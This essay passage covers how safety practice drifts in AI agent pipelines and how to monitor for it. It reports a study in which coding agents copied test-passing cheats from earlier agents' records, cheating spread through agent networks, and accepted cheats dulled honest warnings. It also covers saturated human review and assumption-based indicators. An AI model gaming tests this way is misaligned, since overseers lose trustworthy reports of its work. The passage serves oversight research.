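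Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway, because they could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest agent about the faulty test were less effective if the cheat was already marked as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat with that label, compared with 20% for a cheat with no label.

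Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task. It also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

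Snook's practical drift applies to these results only by analogy. The written rule stayed in every agent's instructions while practice moved away from it, and later agents picked up the practice from the record. But the drift Snook describes is slow, while these agents could change their behavior within a single round, and their models' weights stayed the same. Migration is also only an analogy, because the agents did not approach a limit in small steps.

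Memory had a weaker effect than imitation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore remove most of the effect.

Training could make such changes permanent, but Vaid leaves that question open. If developers trained a model on outputs that officers had approved, each round of training would favour whatever officers approve, including omissions they miss. This would be the closest parallel to migration, because a steady pressure would act on the agents themselves.

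All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent that drafts strike options might similarly learn to leave out doubts if the approved options in its records lacked them, but Vaid did not test this.

### What logs can show

The direction of drift is easier to see in an agent pipeline than in a human organisation. Software can record every prompt, tool call and approval, whereas the mechanics at Alaska Airlines did not have to write down their measurements. An engineer can see from a log that the median approval time has fallen from six minutes to 40 seconds, and who raised a threshold and when.

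But logs record actions, not the boundary of safe performance, so they cannot show whether 40 seconds was long enough to notice that a clearance belonged to the building next door. In the invented example, every log entry between 10:00 and 10:30 would describe a correct step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human oversight can become saturated long before any visible failure gets past it.

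Collecting more data does not solve this. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson notes that NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 measures a month just before it lost *Columbia*. None of them helped predict the accident or reveal that the programme was moving toward higher risk.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. This measures review quality directly, but a small test can mislead. An officer who misses 1 error in 10 has about a 12% chance of catching all 20 planted errors (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A false strike option is also dangerous, so engineers would have to make sure it could never reach a firing unit. Otherwise, the test could end like the Navy exercise in which a pilot fired a live missile instead of a dummy.

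### Indicators based on assumptions

Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a system's safety instead of collecting everything. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that one of these assumptions is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act to prevent an accident. She adapted the idea from a planning method that RAND, a research organisation, developed mainly for the US Army. The Flight Safety Foundation (2018) describes her approach in four steps: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and assumptions, develop indicators, and plan what to do.

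In these terms, migration is movement toward states in which the original assumptions no longer hold. This makes the problem more manageable because nobody has to know exactly where the safety boundary lies. The analyst can list the assumptions behind the hazard analysis, and others can check whether they still hold. But nobody will monitor an assumption that the analyst never noticed.

Some of the assumptions behind the invented pipeline could have these indicators:

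| Assumption | Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer examines each option** | Time from opening an option to approving it | An open screen does not prove that anyone is reading it |
| **The officer stops bad options** | Share of options rejected | It also falls when the agents improve |
| **Exceptions are temporary** | Number and age of exceptions | Informal workarounds do not appear |
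| **The pipeline is still the one that the analyst examined** | Changes to models, prompts, tools and thresholds since the last hazard analysis | One change of model may matter more than 20 small edits |

Review time must be measured from when the officer opens the option, because time from submission includes waiting in the queue. In the study by Yu, Jia and colleagues, the median time between an agent's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as comments declined. The reviewers probably had longer queues, but a manager who measured only the total time could have concluded that they had become more careful.

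The rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose 10% of options are bad and the officer catches 80% of them, and so rejects 8% of all options. If the rate falls to 4%, the agents may have halved their errors (5% × 80%), or the officer may be catching only half as many (10% × 40%). The supervisor can distinguish the two by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the officer catches.

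Carlucci and colleagues also recommend tracking the age and number of exceptions, and comparing the volume of agents' work with reviewers' capacity. All of this requires a list of the agents in use. A list covering the whole Pentagon may be unrealistic, since the defence official who spoke to Defense One expected governing every agent to be nearly impossible. A single headquarters could still keep one for the agents that contribute to strike options.

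Leveson distinguishes several kinds of response. A shaping action keeps an assumption true. For example, a program might block approval of an option whose clearance is for another building. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, for example by letting the officer withdraw an approval. A signpost is a foreseeable change that triggers a planned response. Replacing a model should be a signpost because it can break an assumption with no trend beforehand. The response might be to repeat the hazard analysis and recalibrate the monitoring before the new model handles real work.

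Unplanned changes require regular checks of whether the assumptions still hold. Keating reports that after the Minab school strike, Palantir upgraded Maven to re-review its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This review tests the assumption that stored intelligence is current, but only if it draws on newer information.

An indicator is useful only if someone has the authority and the duty to act on it. Two years before the Bhopal gas leak, an audit reported many of the conditions that led to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure the plant corrected them. Indicators can drift as well. When managers at Bhopal switched off the refrigeration, they also raised the temperature threshold for the alarm. A headquarters could do the same by lowering the minimum review time whenever its officers fell behind, so the people under pressure to approve options faster should not set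 that minimum.
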